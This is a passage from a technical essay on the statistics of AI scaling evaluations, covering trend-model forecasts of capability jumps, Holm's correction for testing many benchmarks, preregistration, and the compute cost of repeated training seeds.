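| Trend model | Fitted constants | Forecast from 4 smaller sizes | Forecast from 6 smaller sizes |
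|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 1 | 43% | 46% |
| Smooth curve | 2 | 52% | 54% |
| Curve with a bend | 3 | 61% to nearly 100% | 61% |

The bend predicts the measured 61%, and the smooth curve misses by more than 6 points. This is only moderate evidence for the bend, because the smooth curve's miss would be a little over two standard errors if each score came from one run with the noise assumed above. The bend's forecast has a standard error of about 3 points, so its exact hit is partly luck. The extra sizes also show that the jump is a gradual improvement starting at 2 billion parameters, with accuracy rising by about 5 points with each half-doubling after that.

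Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, use a more flexible formula. With one bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c_0) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c_1·f)

Here x is the model size or another measure of scale, y is the error rate or another metric, and a is the value y approaches at very large scale. The constants b and c_0 set the height and slope of the first segment, c_1 sets the change in slope, d sets the location of the bend, and f sets its sharpness. With a negative slope followed by a positive one, the curve can describe a score that falls and then recovers, which an ordinary power law can't.

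On language tasks, this type of formula gave the best forecast of held-out points at larger scales in 75% of cases, while no older formula was best in more than 10%. But the points used for fitting normally included the region around the bend, so the result shows that the formula can continue a curve after a bend, which is easier than predicting a bend from the flat part before it. With one bend, the formula has six constants, so it can't be tested on a family of five models unless the evaluator fixes some constants in advance. For example, if small models are guessing, c_0 is zero and the chance level determines b.

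Some researchers get more data points by using several checkpoints from each training run. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see, fitted competing formulas to 47 checkpoints of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then measured the formulas' errors on 33 checkpoints of models with 4 and 8 billion. Checkpoints from one run share that run's random variation, so 47 checkpoints contain less information than 47 separate runs.

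The evaluator should also check whether the forecast depends on a few data points. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses further training on a task to predict when models will rise above chance. It repeats its fits without the last checkpoints, and with fewer, more widely spaced checkpoints.

### Correcting for many tests

A developer who looks for jumps on many benchmarks will probably find some by chance. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false positive across all the tests at 5% or less. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

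| Benchmark | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | significant |
| B | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant |
| C | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | not significant, stop |
| D | 0.022 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | not significant |
| E | 0.400 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | not significant |

Benchmark D's p-value is below its own limit, but D does not count as significant because the procedure stopped before reaching it. Without any correction, four of the five benchmarks would have counted as significant. With the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5, only A would have.

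The method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose m_0 of the benchmarks have no real effect. Before the first of these passes, the procedure has accepted only real effects, so at least m_0 benchmarks remain and the limit is at most 0.05/m_0. The chance that any of the m_0 p-values falls below that limit is at most m_0 × 0.05/m_0, or 5%. This holds even if the tests aren't independent, which matters because every benchmark tests the same models.

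Correcting for multiple comparisons can change conclusions even on a long test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to the 36 pairwise comparisons between the MMLU scores of nine models listed in Meta's report on Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of these gaps is more than two standard errors, so all three would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas used the weaker unpaired test because the models' answers to individual questions are not public. A paired test using those answers might have found some of these differences significant.

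Holm's method works only if the evaluator counts every benchmark and every pair of sizes that the developer examined. A developer who tried 40 benchmarks and reports the best five should start by dividing the significance threshold by 40.

### What to fix in advance and publish

Before testing the models, the evaluator should write down the claim, the smallest effect that matters, the prompts, the metrics, the number of runs, questions and answers, the trend models, and the tests that Holm's method will cover. Reveron-Fonseca recorded such a plan before any run started. The final test used new maps that the software would open only once, after he had committed to the analysis. He added one comparison after seeing some of the results and labelled it exploratory, which lets readers give it less weight.

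The published results should include every benchmark tried and every model's score on each question, so that other people can run paired comparisons, account for groups of related questions and try other metrics. Miller also recommends reporting the number of questions and, for each pair of models, the difference in their average scores, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between their scores on individual questions. In his invented example, one model scores lower than another on two of three benchmarks, but only its higher score on the third is statistically significant.

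Evaluators can repeat the test on new questions to check whether the trend arose by chance from the original set, and on a second model family to check whether it depends on how one developer trains its models. The trend may bend at a different model size in the second family, so evaluators should state in advance how large a difference would still count as confirmation.

Published reports follow only parts of this list. Miller notes that the Llama 3 report, unlike most, gives error bars with its scores. But he points out that it ignores groups of related questions, so some of its intervals are probably too narrow, and that it applies the formula for right-or-wrong answers to fractional scores, so others are too wide. Wang adds that its unpaired intervals provide little new information, since anyone can compute them from the accuracy and the number of questions. METR publishes an interval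 with each time horizon, and the maintainers of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench release results for individual tasks.

Repeated training runs are less common than error bars. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all its models with up to 3.1 billion parameters. It describes this as uncommon and cites two comparisons that used one run per method for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

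The main objection to repeating training runs with new seeds is the amount of compute required. The experiments with 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion training tokens, and the researchers could not repeat them all. They trained two more seeds of the configuration that their conclusions relied on most, which was enough to show that one result was less secure. The gains in every benchmark category appeared in all three seeds, but an improvement in retrieving exact text appeared in only two, so they based their conclusion about retrieval on other evidence.

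Skipping repeat runs can lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the usual error bar. Until then, the project had compared training recipes as if that variation were zero.

In the five-model example, the extra models nearly double the training compute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. The original family then takes 1.33 times as much compute as its largest model alone. In the same units, the four repeated runs at 2 and 4 billion parameters add 0.63, and the two intermediate sizes add another 0.63. Training the whole family two more times would add 2.66 and still give no results between 2 and 4 billion parameters.
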